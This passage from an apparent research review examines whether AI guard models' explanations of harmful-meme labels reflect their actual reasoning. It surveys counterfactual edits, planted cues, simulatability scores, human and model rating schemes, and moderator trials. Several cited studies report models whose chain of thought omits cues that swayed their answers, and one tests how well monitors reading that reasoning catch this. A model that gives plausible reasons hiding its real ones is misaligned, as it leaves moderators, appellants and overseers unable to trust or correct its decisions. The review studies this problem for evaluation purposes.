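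Testing a model's explanations by changing the image or text matters for memes, because their harm often comes from combining the two. One example puts the text "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. A guard model, which labels content as harmful or harmless, should label the text alone harmless, but its explanation should mention that adding a picture could change the label. For the whole meme, the explanation should mention that neither part would be harmful alone. Both claims are easy to check by running the model on the text, the picture and the whole meme.

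Kamalov applied the idea to dementia prognosis, using language models to explain the predictions of a separate model. When the language models stated whether a missing medical test would change the prediction, they were correct in only 27% to 41% of cases. A loop that checked these statements against the prediction model raised accuracy to 69% for open-weight language models and 99.9% for a proprietary one. For claims of this kind, running the prediction model is more reliable than using a language model's unaided explanation.

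### Planting a cue

Editing only the features that an explanation cites can miss influences that the explanation leaves out. To find those, researchers add a cue that should not affect the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions the cue in cases where it does affect the answer. The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), which found that cues such as a suggested answer could influence text-only models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning.

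Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, extended the method to images. They took 100 questions about which of two objects in a picture was closer to the camera, with a coloured box around each object. They made two versions of each question, one with a cue pointing to the right answer and one with the cue pointing to the wrong answer. Cues in the text included a hint, asterisks around one option and the order of the options. Cues in the image included a written hint, a thicker box around one object and the objects' left-right positions. If a model answered the first version correctly and the second incorrectly, GPT-4.1 classified its reasoning as relying on the cue, dismissing it or never mentioning it.

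Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason mentioned the cues much more often than other models, whose rate was close to zero on these questions. But even the reasoning models mentioned image cues less often than text cues, and they almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or the position of an object.

Balasubramanian and colleagues found a similar difference with cues that occur naturally in photographs. All the models fairly often acknowledged using the background when classifying birds as water birds or land birds. But none acknowledged using the person's gender when judging whether a celebrity had blond hair, although gender affected the answers and many models mentioned it. The researchers suggest that models acknowledge using a cue when relying on it would seem reasonable. If so, a guard that treats a headscarf or a skin colour as a sign of harm would be especially unlikely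 to give that as its reason. This is only a hypothesis, and the study did not test moderation.

In some cases, the model's reasoning supported the right answer, but the model then abruptly chose the one the cue suggested. An automatic check for contradictions would catch these cases. They were less common with image cues, which explanations are also least likely to mention.

*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* shows that influences on a model's answer are easier to detect in its reasoning when the reader knows what to look for. The experiment put a maths problem entirely inside a picture and added a hint at a wrong answer in the text. A second model then read the reasoning. When told to look for a hint, it could often detect the hint's influence on models trained to reason. It did worse on those models when asked only whether the reasoning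 relied on the text or the picture, because their long, fluent chains of thought seemed to rely on the picture. A moderator reading a guard's explanation will rarely know which cue to look for.

### Omission and unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation can omit a cue and still be faithful in what it includes. They planted cues in text questions for three small language models. When a cue swayed an answer, at least 80% of the explanations did not mention it. Yet in many settings, replacing such an explanation with three dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time, so the explanations had some effect on the answers.

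Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many explanations for each question. When the cue was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 explanations. They take this as evidence that many single explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful. For the other two models the chance stayed below 50%, and for cues hidden in metadata or formatting, writing more explanations hardly raised the chance of a mention.

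The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't much help someone who reads only one explanation. If a model mentioned the professor in just 13% of its explanations, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of 16 mentioned him (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but the others would still omit something that changed the answer. An explanation that affects an answer can also give the wrong reason for it. If a guard flagged a post because of the poster's name but explained only that the caption was rude, an appeal disputing the rudeness would not address the actual cause, whether we call the explanation incomplete or unfaithful.

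### Predicting a model's behaviour from its explanation

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that planted cues become less useful as models improve, because newer models are harder to sway. Their alternative is to measure whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on a similar input. The observer, another language model, sees the first input and answer and predicts the answer to the second input, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the observer's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is

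NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 text models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of inputs. Most inputs described patients, employees or bank customers. The two inputs in a pair differed in at most two features, and both usually came from real datasets, so the test mostly avoided artificial edits. Explanations helped for every model, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%.

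An explanation could help the observer just by describing how a sensible model would decide, even if it contained nothing specific to the model that wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the results for the three strongest models in each family.

| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
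|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, models' own explanations were better than those borrowed from other models, which is evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions. But the borrowed explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the gain came from information that another capable model could supply.

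Depending on the model, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations were worse than no explanation, because they led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved, again killing the men.

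Explanations helped least on these dilemmas, where the average NSG was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. Moderation also involves contested values, so the NSG of its explanations may be closer to 6.0%. When the task was predicting people's income, however, changing race, sex or age did not make misleading explanations more likely. The omission of gender from explanations in the hair-colour test may therefore not extend to every task.

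Predictions are easiest to check when a model's explanation includes a rule. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked five vision-language models what share of a drawing must be a certain colour, such as red, before they would call the object that colour. They then showed the models drawings with different amounts of colour. GPT-5-mini's answers broke its stated rule in nearly 60% of cases involving objects with a familiar colour. In one case, its threshold was 50% and its reasoning described an apple as mostly white, but its answer was still "red".

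People did not follow their stated rules exactly either. The 173 participants gave average thresholds of 52% to 60%, depending on when they were asked, but began calling drawings coloured at about half that level. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to people overestimating how much of a drawing is coloured. People differed more clearly from the models in treating apples and plain shapes alike. After the researchers controlled for the density of the drawings, the models still followed their rules less often for objects with a familiar colour than for shapes, by 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and up to 32 for Qwen3.5-9B. A guard might similarly state a policy rule and then break it when a picture resembles content that is usually harmful.

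### What can go wrong with an edit

An edit can change more than the researcher intended. A sample instruction in the 2025 paper by Ding and colleagues replaces a firefighter's hose with a cello and also turns the man into a woman. If the answer changed, nobody could tell which edit caused it. The limit in the 2026 paper still allows changes to nearly 30% of the pixels outside the target. Replacing the skunk photograph with one of roses changes the colours, background and lighting as well as the animal.

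A label can also change by chance, as GuardReasoner-VL's verdicts sometimes did when Na ran it again on the same image. A test that runs the guard only once before and once after the edit would count some chance changes as effects of the edit. Running the guard several times on each version would separate chance changes from the edit's effects.

Asking for an explanation can affect the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests, many of which alter the input and compare the predictions, do not suit explanations that language models write about themselves. It notes that asking for an explanation can make predictions worse. Javadov and colleagues found a median drop of 3.6 points in task performance among open-weight models, although their main results held when they used the same prompt on both sides of the comparison. A guard that normally explains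 its labels should therefore explain them for both the original and the edited content.

A more basic problem arises when a post has several features that would each justify the label. Suppose a meme combines a racial slur with a degrading picture, and the guard's explanation mentions only the slur. Removing the slur leaves the label unchanged, but the slur may still have been a real reason. Researchers can check by testing the slur and the picture separately, then removing both. If either one alone produces "harmful" and removing both produces "harmless", each was sufficient, so the explanation was incomplete but gave a real reason. The number of combinations doubles with each extra feature, so this works best for short explanations.

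### Harmful content and newer models

No published study appears to have tested a moderation guard's explanations by editing the features they cite in harmful images, memes or videos. The strongest models of late 2026 don't seem to have been tested this way either. The nearest evidence on recent models concerns other decisions. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) examined how GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other models decided whether a deployment should go ahead. Some edits substantially changed the models' decisions, but the models didn't mention them in their explanations. They were more likely to mention changes to numbers than changes to prose, perhaps because numbers are easier to name.

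Researchers could run a first test without editing any images, because Hateful Memes already contains benign confounders. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) describes one. The hateful version pairs a man in traditional dress with a caption containing the word "blast" to make a racist joke about explosions. The harmless version shows friends dancing at a party instead. If a guard model's explanation of the first meme relies on the man's appearance, the model should label the second meme differently. Captions are even easier to change, and researchers can write new ones to test a particular claim.

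Such a test should use guards that were not trained on Hateful Memes. GuardReasoner-VL, for example, was trained on it and might label both versions correctly from memory. Its explanation would then pass the test whether or not it reflected the reasoning behind the label.

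## What human checkers rate when they rate an explanation

Researchers who study harmful memes more often ask people to rate a guard model's explanations, and seldom test them by editing the meme and running the model again. A rater who sees the meme, the label and the explanation can judge grounding, harm attribution and entailment, but not faithfulness, which is whether the explanation reflects the reasoning behind the label. Some studies still ask people to rate "faithfulness" and report high scores.

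### Reasons written by people

*Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes* (Hee, Chong and Lee, 2023) introduced HatReD, a dataset in which four native English speakers explain why 3,228 memes from Facebook's collection are hateful. The writers knew that every meme was hateful and saw the kind of group it attacked, the type of attack, and a list of names and places that Google's software associated with the picture. Each explanation had to follow a fixed pattern, such as a verb, the target and what the meme implies about the target.

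The writers then rated one another's reasons for 1,200 of the memes, with three raters scoring each reason for fluency and relevance. Fluency ran from 1 (unreadable) to 5 (no grammatical errors), and relevance ran from 1 (the reason misrepresents the hate the meme implies) to 5 (reflects it accurately). The averages were 4.97 for fluency and 4.81 for relevance, and all three raters agreed on the relevance score for 81.2% of the reasons.

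These raters could easily have come to judge reasons alike, because they wrote in the same format and discussed the poorly rated reasons after each of four trial rounds. Evaluators whom Hee and colleagues recruited for a later test gave the human-written reasons 4.35 for relevance. That test used a different selection of memes, so the change of raters may not explain the whole gap, but 4.35 is probably closer to the rating an outsider would give.

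The same evaluators rated reasons from six language models trained on HatReD. The models wrote almost as fluently as people, with average fluency scores of 4.34 to 4.87, but their relevance scores were only 2.28 to 3.11. The model with the lowest relevance had the second-highest fluency, so fluency did not indicate whether a reason was correct.

The relevance question tests whether an explanation attributes the harm correctly. It can't show whether the explanation reflects the reasoning behind the label, because Facebook's annotators labelled the memes and four other people wrote HatReD's reasons afterwards.

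### Asking raters about faithfulness

In *MemeIntel*, Kmainasi, Hasnat and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, MemeXplain, by having GPT-4o explain existing labels. It covers the English Hateful Memes and a set of Arabic memes that annotators had checked for propaganda. The researchers told GPT-4o that a human expert had already classified the image, gave it the label, and instructed it not to change the label. They then asked it to explain why the picture and text had led the expert to that classification, without giving it any record of the expert's reasons.

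Six annotators rated the explanations, three for each one. They saw the meme, the label and the explanation, and were told they didn't have to agree with the label. They scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness.

The guideline defines faithfulness as "how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind the assigned label" and says a faithful explanation stays true to "the actual reasoning used for classification". No rater had seen that reasoning. But the top score requires an explanation that "fully and accurately reflects the correct reasoning", which raters can assess. Reasoning is correct if a careful person would accept it as a justification, whether or not anyone used it to choose the label.

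On this faithfulness scale, the guard that labels every skunk "harmful" would probably get a 5 for its invented explanation that the skunk meme is a mock compliment, because that explanation describes the meme correctly and justifies the label. It would probably get only a 1 or 2 for giving its real reason, that the picture contains a skunk.

Kmainasi and colleagues also trained a Llama model on GPT-4o's explanations and had people rate a sample of 100 of its own.

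| Explanations | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Hateful Memes | 4.01 | 4.04 | 4.18 |
| GPT-4o, Arabic memes, in Arabic | 4.64 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| GPT-4o, Arabic memes, in English | 3.91 | 3.81 | 4.50 |
| Llama, Hateful Memes | 4.41 | 4.43 | 4.44 |
| Llama, Arabic memes | 4.63 | 4.56 | 4.74 |

Average faithfulness is never more than 0.10 from average plausibility, whereas clarity is up to 0.69 away from plausibility. The raters seem to have treated faithfulness and plausibility as nearly the same question. (Averages can't settle this, since two sets of scores can have the same average and differ on every item.)

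Kmainasi and colleagues conclude from the ratings that GPT-4o's explanations are reliable enough to serve as a gold standard. That is reasonable if the aim is to teach a model what an acceptable justification looks like. But the ratings are not evidence that the explanations record how a person or a model chose a label.

*MemeLogos* (Gu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also reports human ratings of faithfulness. Its system looks up rules about harmful memes and reasons from them before giving a verdict. Three annotators rated its reasoning on 1,000 memes and gave it 4.43 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 3.73 for the underlying Qwen model with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. The annotators agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They were evidently applying a similar standard, but none of them could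 observe how the model reached its decision, so their agreement doesn't show that the written reasoning reflects it.

Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that the reasoning procedure affects the labels. When Gu and colleagues replaced it with a standard way of using the retrieved rules, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 64.6%. The reasons the system states could still differ from the ones that decide a particular case.

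### Coherent but not very helpful

Mei and colleagues asked narrower questions about ExPO-HM, their explain-first detector for hateful memes, and about a baseline trained with standard reinforcement learning. Three crowd workers judged each example. All had at least an undergraduate education and knew meme culture. They saw the meme, the target group, an expert's reason, and each model's label and explanation in random order.

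Raters judged coherence by answering yes or no to whether the decision followed logically from the explanation. They said yes for 96% of the baseline's outputs and 100% of ExPO-HM's.

The checkers rated helpfulness from 0 to 4, based on how much the explanation helped them understand why the meme was hateful or benign. A 1 means the explanation touches on the content but is too vague to support moderation, and a 2 means it is "usable only with major edits". A 4 means it is accurate and specific, and a moderator could use it as written. The averages were 1.6 for the baseline and 2.2 for ExPO-HM, with an alpha of 0.71.

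An explanation can support its label and still omit most of what is wrong with a meme. The published picture of the rating form includes a meme that uses a slur to advertise transgender people for sale. One model's explanation was that the slur is derogatory and dehumanizing, which supports the label "hateful." The expert's reason was that the meme treats people as objects that someone can buy, but the model's explanation left out the sale. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on coherence even if a moderator would have to rewrite its explanations.

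The main questions from these studies correspond to the five properties as follows.

| Question for raters | Scale | Property it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hee and colleagues, relevance: does the reason reflect the hate that the meme implies? | 1–5 | Harm attribution |
| Kmainasi and colleagues, plausibility: does the explanation support the label and seem reasonable? | 1–5 | Plausibility and entailment |
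| Kmainasi and colleagues, faithfulness: does the explanation reflect the logic behind the label? | 1–5 | Harm attribution and entailment |
| Mei and colleagues, coherence: does the decision follow from the explanation? | Yes or no | Entailment |
| Mei and colleagues, helpfulness: does the explanation help the rater understand why the meme is hateful or benign? | 0–4 | Harm attribution |

None of the questions measures grounding separately. Raters could lower the plausibility or helpfulness score when an explanation misdescribes the picture, but readers couldn't tell from the score whether the explanation was wrong about the picture or about the harm. An easy improvement would be to ask separately whether each statement about the picture is true, as Wang and colleagues did with a model.

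### How much a score of four is worth

A rating of about 4 out of 5 means little unless we know what a bad explanation would get. *Distinguishing Right from Wrong in Debates* (2026) allows a comparison. For each meme in a Chinese dataset, people wrote one explanation of why it is harmful and another of why it isn't, each about 30 words long. One explanation in each pair therefore supports the wrong label. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

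| Memes | Explanation argues for | Soundness | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | 4.81 | 4.79 |
| Harmful | Not harmful | 4.25 | 3.92 |
| Not harmful | Harmful | 3.68 | 3.27 |
| Not harmful | Not harmful | 4.65 | 4.71 |

Raters preferred the explanations for the correct label, so their scores are somewhat informative. But every explanation for the wrong label scored above the midpoint on average, and the defences of harmful memes got 4.25 for soundness. GPT-4o's explanations of Hateful Memes got 4.04 for plausibility. The two studies used different raters, memes and wording, and the Chinese explanations were edited to be persuasive, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, they show that people may give a 4 to a competent argument for a false conclusion.

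Agreement between raters can look better than it is too. Kmainasi and colleagues measured it with an index that compares the variance of the scores for an item (S²) with the largest variance that the scale allows:

r = 1 − S² / σ²

On a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible variance is σ² = (5² + 1²)/2 − 3² = 4. The index averaged above 0.92 on Hateful Memes, which the paper describes as strong agreement. But if three raters ignored the explanations and tossed a coin each time to choose between 4 and 5, the expected variance would be 0.25, and the index would average 1 − 0.25/4 = 0.94. The index is high whenever raters stay in the same part of the scale, even if they can't tell a good explanation from a bad one. Krippendorff's alpha would be close to 0 for the coin-tossers, so the alphas that Mei and colleagues and Gu and colleagues report are stronger evidence that their raters were distinguishing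 between explanations.

### Measuring overlap with a reference

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many studies compare a model's explanation with a reference explanation automatically. BLEU measures how many short word sequences in the model's text also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. BERTScore uses a language model to match words with similar meanings, so a paraphrase can still score well.

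An important error can reduce word overlap very little, as one of Hee and colleagues' examples shows. A meme presents an elderly white man as the face of terrorism. The T5 model, working from a caption that omitted the man's race, wrote that the meme "vilifies the muslim by suggesting that they are terrorists". After the researchers added "white" to the caption, T5 wrote the same sentence with "white" in place of "muslim". The two sentences share eight of their nine words, but the first names the wrong target.

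Across the six models, overlap roughly tracked human ratings. T5 had the highest BLEU and the highest relevance, and the model with the lowest BLEU had the lowest relevance. The BLEU and relevance rankings differed among the models in between. For example, VL-T5 had a BLEU of 0.180 and a relevance of 2.60, while a combination of RoBERTa and GPT-2 had a BLEU of 0.068 but a slightly higher relevance of 2.68.

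In Xing and colleagues' test, BERTScore hardly distinguished the models, with every score between 95.9 and 97.8. BLEU never exceeded 2.2, which they attribute to its failure to match different wordings of the same idea. The models also ranked differently on ROUGE and BERTScore. Gemini-3 had a much higher ROUGE than LLaVA-1.6-7B (11.64 against 4.33) but a slightly lower BERTScore (97.28 against 97.39).

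An explanation can get a high BERTScore even if its conclusion is wrong. Kmainasi and colleagues' trained Llama model labeled a harmless pun about nationality and species as hate speech and generated an explanation supporting that label. The explanation scored 0.63 against a reference that described the meme as harmless wordplay. The untrained Llama averaged 0.66 over the whole test set, so supporting the opposite label lowered the score little compared with ordinary differences in wording.

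References also limit what counts as a good reason. HatReD has 3,304 reasons for 3,228 memes, so nearly every meme has just one. A guard that gives a different but equally valid reason loses points.

### Language models as raters

A model judge can recognize a paraphrase and can, in principle, detect when two similar sentences name different targets. Mei and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score each explanation from 0 to 10 for how well it matched the reference reason from HatReD. Their published prompt includes the reference, the explanation and the predicted label, but not the meme. With only this information, a judge can check the explanation's harm attribution against the reference but can't check its description of the picture.

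Mei and colleagues compared scores from the judge, GPT-4o mini, with the human helpfulness ratings, rescaled to 0 to 10. People gave the baseline 4.1 and ExPO-HM 5.5, while GPT-4o mini gave them 5.2 and 6.2. Mei and colleagues describe this as high agreement about the improvement. But with only two systems, random scoring would rank them correctly half the time. The comparison also doesn't show whether people and the judge gave high scores to the same explanations.

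Four other judges scored the same outputs. All five ranked ExPO-HM first at both model sizes, but their scores varied. The larger ExPO-HM model got 5.0 from GPT-5 and 7.0 from Gemma-3. On the prompt's scale, 5 is satisfactory and 7 is good. The judges also disagreed about smaller differences between methods. Three scored the 3B model higher after ordinary fine-tuning than after direct preference optimization, and the other two did the opposite.

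Mei and colleagues also reworded the prompt, and the scores moved by at most 0.2 points. But the new prompt told the judge to give at most 2 points if the guard had wrongly labelled a meme "not hateful". A guard could therefore raise its average explanation score just by labelling more hateful memes correctly.

*Learn Before You Judge* (2026) gives a judge the meme, a human reason and two explanations, and asks it which explanation is more informative and which is more consistent with the human reason. Comparing explanations directly reduces the effect of some judges being stricter than others, but the method still favours the guard model whose reasons resemble those of one person.

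*SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human evaluators as judges of explanations from more systems. Both scored the explanations from 0 to 10, with access to the video and a reference answer. The paper's own system, also called SafeWatch, is a guard model that describes a video, labels it and then explains the labels. In the table, accuracy is the average over six categories of harm.

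| System | Label accuracy | Score from GPT-4o | Score from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeWatch-8B | 72.6 | 7.17 | 8.21 |
| GPT-4o | 43.4 | 6.52 | 7.60 |
| InternVL2-26B | 37.8 | 5.67 | 7.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.5 | 5.33 | 7.91 |
| InternVL2-8B | 29.1 | 5.07 | 4.41 |
| Holmes-VAD | 18.1 | 4.83 | 4.75 |
| LlavaGuard-34B | 20.1 | 4.30 | 7.02 |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.75, which is fairly good for seven systems, but they differ sharply on LlavaGuard. GPT-4o ranked LlavaGuard's explanations last, while people scored them far above those of InternVL2-8B. People also gave LlavaGuard 7.02 although its average accuracy was only about 20%. Its F1 was much better, at 67.8, so the accuracy figure may understate its performance. The evaluators were not mainly rewarding correct identification of the harm.

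SafeWatch had an advantage with both kinds of rater. Several AI models discussed each video to produce the reference answers, and SafeWatch was trained on nearly 200,000 videos annotated in the same way. An explanation in the style of that training data would naturally resemble the reference. SafeWatch's explanations were also the highest rated in the table, and it writes them after its labels.

Automatic judges may do better on narrower questions. In Ding and colleagues' counterfactual tests, the automatic score usually matched people's verdicts, but the task was only to check whether an answer and its explanation fitted a known edit. For open-ended ratings, even an automatic judge that agreed perfectly with people could not tell which reasons produced the label, because people can't tell either.

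### When raters disagree about what is harmful

A low rating can mean that the explanation is poor or that the rater disagrees with the label. Someone who thinks the skunk meme is friendly teasing may give a low plausibility score to any explanation of why it is harmful, even one that describes the mockery accurately. Kmainasi and colleagues told raters they needn't agree with the label, but people may still find it hard to call an argument reasonable when they reject its conclusion.

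Raters often disagree about harm. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) examined annotations of 300 posts about a German state election, all of which TikTok had removed. Annotators agreed well about whether a post was political (alpha 0.81), but much less about whether it was intolerant (0.48, below the common reliability threshold of 0.667). In *AdamMeme* (2025), which tests models on harmful memes, evaluators agreed strongly about whether reference explanations were concise, informative, readable and sound, but only moderately about whether they were persuasive, so raters also differ on plausibility, the property they are best placed to report.

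Averaging ratings hides disagreement between raters. If two raters give an explanation 5 and a third gives it 1, the average is 3.7, about the same as if all three had found it fairly good. Ruiz and colleagues recommend keeping the individual judgements when annotators disagree and comparing a model's answers with the full distribution. If three of five people call a post intolerant, for example, a model should ideally give that answer in about 60% of its runs.

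By this measure, larger models weren't always better. On intolerance, where 0 is a perfect match, Gemma 3 had an error of 0.17 at 12B and 0.31 at 27B, and Qwen2.5-VL had an error of 0.12 at 7B and 0.20 at 72B. A low error doesn't necessarily mean that a model is sensitive to disagreement, because a model that nearly always answered "not intolerant" would also do well if most annotators considered most of the posts tolerant.

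Studies of explanations could handle disagreement by having raters label each meme before they see the explanation, then reporting separate scores from raters who agree with the guard's label and raters who don't. A high score from the second group would be more impressive, because it would mean the explanation seemed reasonable even to people who had labeled the meme differently.

### Asking people to predict the label

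People can help test faithfulness by predicting what the guard will do, as language models did in Mayne and colleagues' study, instead of rating what it wrote. A rater would read the guard's explanation of one meme and then predict its label for an edited version. This also avoids arguments about what is harmful, because the correct answer is whatever label the guard outputs.

Suppose raters predict the guard's labels for ten edited versions of the skunk meme, three of which have a skunk and a harmless caption. The guard that reacts to skunks labels those three "harmful" and labels the other seven sensibly. Raters who see no explanation and judge sensibly will predict seven labels correctly. Raters who read that the caption is a mock compliment will also get seven right, so the plausible explanation doesn't improve their predictions. If the guard had written that any skunk makes a meme harmful,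 raters could predict all ten correctly, although they would probably have rated that explanation very low.

The example works because the guard labels three of the edited memes differently than a sensible person would. If it labeled every edited meme as a sensible person would, raters could predict its labels without reading the explanation. The test therefore needs a comparison group that sees no explanations, and preferably another that reads explanations from a different model, as Mayne and colleagues' observers did.

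Hiding information from raters can also make the ordinary questions better tests. Mei and colleagues' raters saw the label when they judged whether it followed from the explanation, which may have made it easier to say yes. A stricter test of entailment would be to hide the label and have raters infer it from the explanation. A rater who read that "teasing this mild would distress nobody" would answer "harmless", contradicting the guard's actual label.

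Researchers could test the faithfulness questions on explanations from a guard model whose reasons they already know. They could train one guard to flag every image of a skunk, collect the explanations in which it cites a mock compliment in the caption, and mix them with explanations from a guard that does respond to the caption. If raters gave both sets the same faithfulness score, the questions would not be measuring faithfulness.

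Raters' predictions are also an imperfect measure of whether an explanation is faithful. A rater may draw the wrong conclusion from a faithful explanation, especially a vague one. An explanation can also improve predictions without reflecting the model's reasoning, as the meaningless highlights do in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. If a guard wrote longer explanations whenever its label was likely to change, raters who noticed the pattern would make better predictions even if every stated reason were false.

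## How explanations affect moderators, appeals and audits

Ratings measure what people think of an explanation, but not how it affects a moderator's decision about a post. The main danger is overreliance, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines as accepting an AI system's incorrect output, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. Researchers can detect overreliance by comparing the decisions of people who saw an explanation with those of people who didn't.

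### Arguments about hateful tweets

In an early test, Wang, Hee and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3 write explanations for 100 tweets (*Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, 2023). Three annotators had already judged whether each tweet was hateful. The researchers chose 25 tweets that no annotator had called hateful, 25 that one had, 25 that two had and 25 that all three had.

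The researchers told GPT-3 which label to defend rather than letting it choose. For each tweet, it explained why the tweet was hateful and why it wasn't, once with a short prompt and once with a prompt to think step by step. Along with the tweet, participants saw one explanation, explanations for both labels, only background information, or nothing else. The study used 2,400 crowd workers in the United States, three for each tweet in each of eight conditions, which works out at one tweet per person.

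They rated how hateful the tweet was from 1 to 5 and, if it came with an explanation, rated the explanation's fluency, persuasiveness and other qualities on the same scale. Without an explanation, the average hatefulness rating was 3.16 for tweets labelled non-hateful and 3.96 for those labelled hateful. The last column shows how one-sided explanations changed these averages, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

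| Tweet's label | Explanation argues for | Prompt | Fluency | Persuasiveness | Change in hatefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-hateful | Hateful | Short | 3.91 | 3.37 | +0.48* |
| Non-hateful | Hateful | Step by step | 3.63 | 3.27 | +0.09 |
| Non-hateful | Non-hateful | Short | 3.33 | 3.03 | −0.43* |
| Non-hateful | Non-hateful | Step by step | 3.65 | 3.21 | −0.47* |
| Hateful | Hateful | Short | 3.85 | 3.60 | −0.02 |
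| Hateful | Hateful | Step by step | 3.65 | 3.38 | +0.43* |
| Hateful | Non-hateful | Short | 3.04 | 2.33 | −0.39* |
| Hateful | Non-hateful | Step by step | 3.42 | 2.79 | −0.15 |

Persuasiveness ratings poorly predicted how much an explanation influenced people. The short defences of hateful tweets had the lowest persuasiveness ratings in the table, but they lowered hatefulness ratings more than the step-by-step defences, which people found more persuasive. One tweet told its reader to ban the Nazis before worrying about the writer's tweets. Three people who saw no explanation rated its hatefulness 2, 2 and 4. Three others read an explanation that it was hateful because it downplayed Nazi ideology. They rated the tweet 4, 1 and 4, although they gave the explanation only 2.0 for persuasiveness.

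Wang, Hee and colleagues report that explanations led evaluators to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified if the evaluators' majority verdict differed from that of people who saw no explanation, so the rate without explanations is zero by definition. They did not measure a fair baseline, which would be how often a second group without explanations disagreed with the first.

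Chance alone could produce a figure of that size. Suppose that if two of a tweet's three original annotators called it hateful, two thirds of people would too. A group of three would then reach a hateful majority with probability 20/27, and two such groups would disagree 38% of the time (2 × 20/27 × 7/27). By the same reasoning, groups would disagree equally often about tweets with one hateful vote. Even if they never disagreed about the unanimous tweets, they would disagree on 19% of the whole set. The shifts in average hatefulness are better evidence that the explanations influenced people, because all the significant shifts were in the direction the explanation argued for.

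Showing arguments for both labels mostly removed these shifts. The average moved by at most 0.15 points, and no change was significant. Many verdicts still changed with the short pairs, but fewer did with the step-by-step pairs. The step-by-step pairs averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received them did not scroll to the end. Excluding those 69 further reduced the number of changed verdicts.

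### Later trials

The GPT-3 result is early and covers only text. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference in a trial of people reporting illegal posts. They showed 450 people in Germany a simulated social media feed of twelve posts, two of them illegal, and asked them to choose which provision of German criminal law each illegal post broke. One group had no AI help. A second saw one suggested provision with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. In both groups with AI help, the AI was designed to be right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

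| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The difference in accuracy when the AI was right was not statistically significant. If we take both differences at face value, the two-sided design leads to more correct choices overall when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time (4.7 / 32.7). Many of the guards in earlier sections are wrong about memes more often than that. But the designs also differed in whether the interface preselected an answer, so the benefit may not come entirely from the counterarguments. The single suggestion did the most harm when the wrong provision was close to the right one, a mistake that a hurried moderator is also likely to miss.

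Professional moderators may be harder to mislead. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), 25 Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 text posts. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the general policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with tags marking the phrases that named a target or dehumanized it. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, while the general rules saved no time. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, even on harmless posts presented as violations.

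The moderators' habits help explain why the general rules had so little effect. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they had looked at the rules only when in doubt and 12% said they had ignored them, while 60% said they had used the tags consistently. The tags came from human annotations and contained no argument, so the result doesn't show that professionals would resist a fluent argument for a wrong label.

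Explanations can also help. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), explanations that a language model wrote from an article's content and social cues improved people's ability to recognize misinformation. There seems to be no trial in which professional moderators judge images with a VLM's explanations beside them.

### Judging an answer without seeing the image

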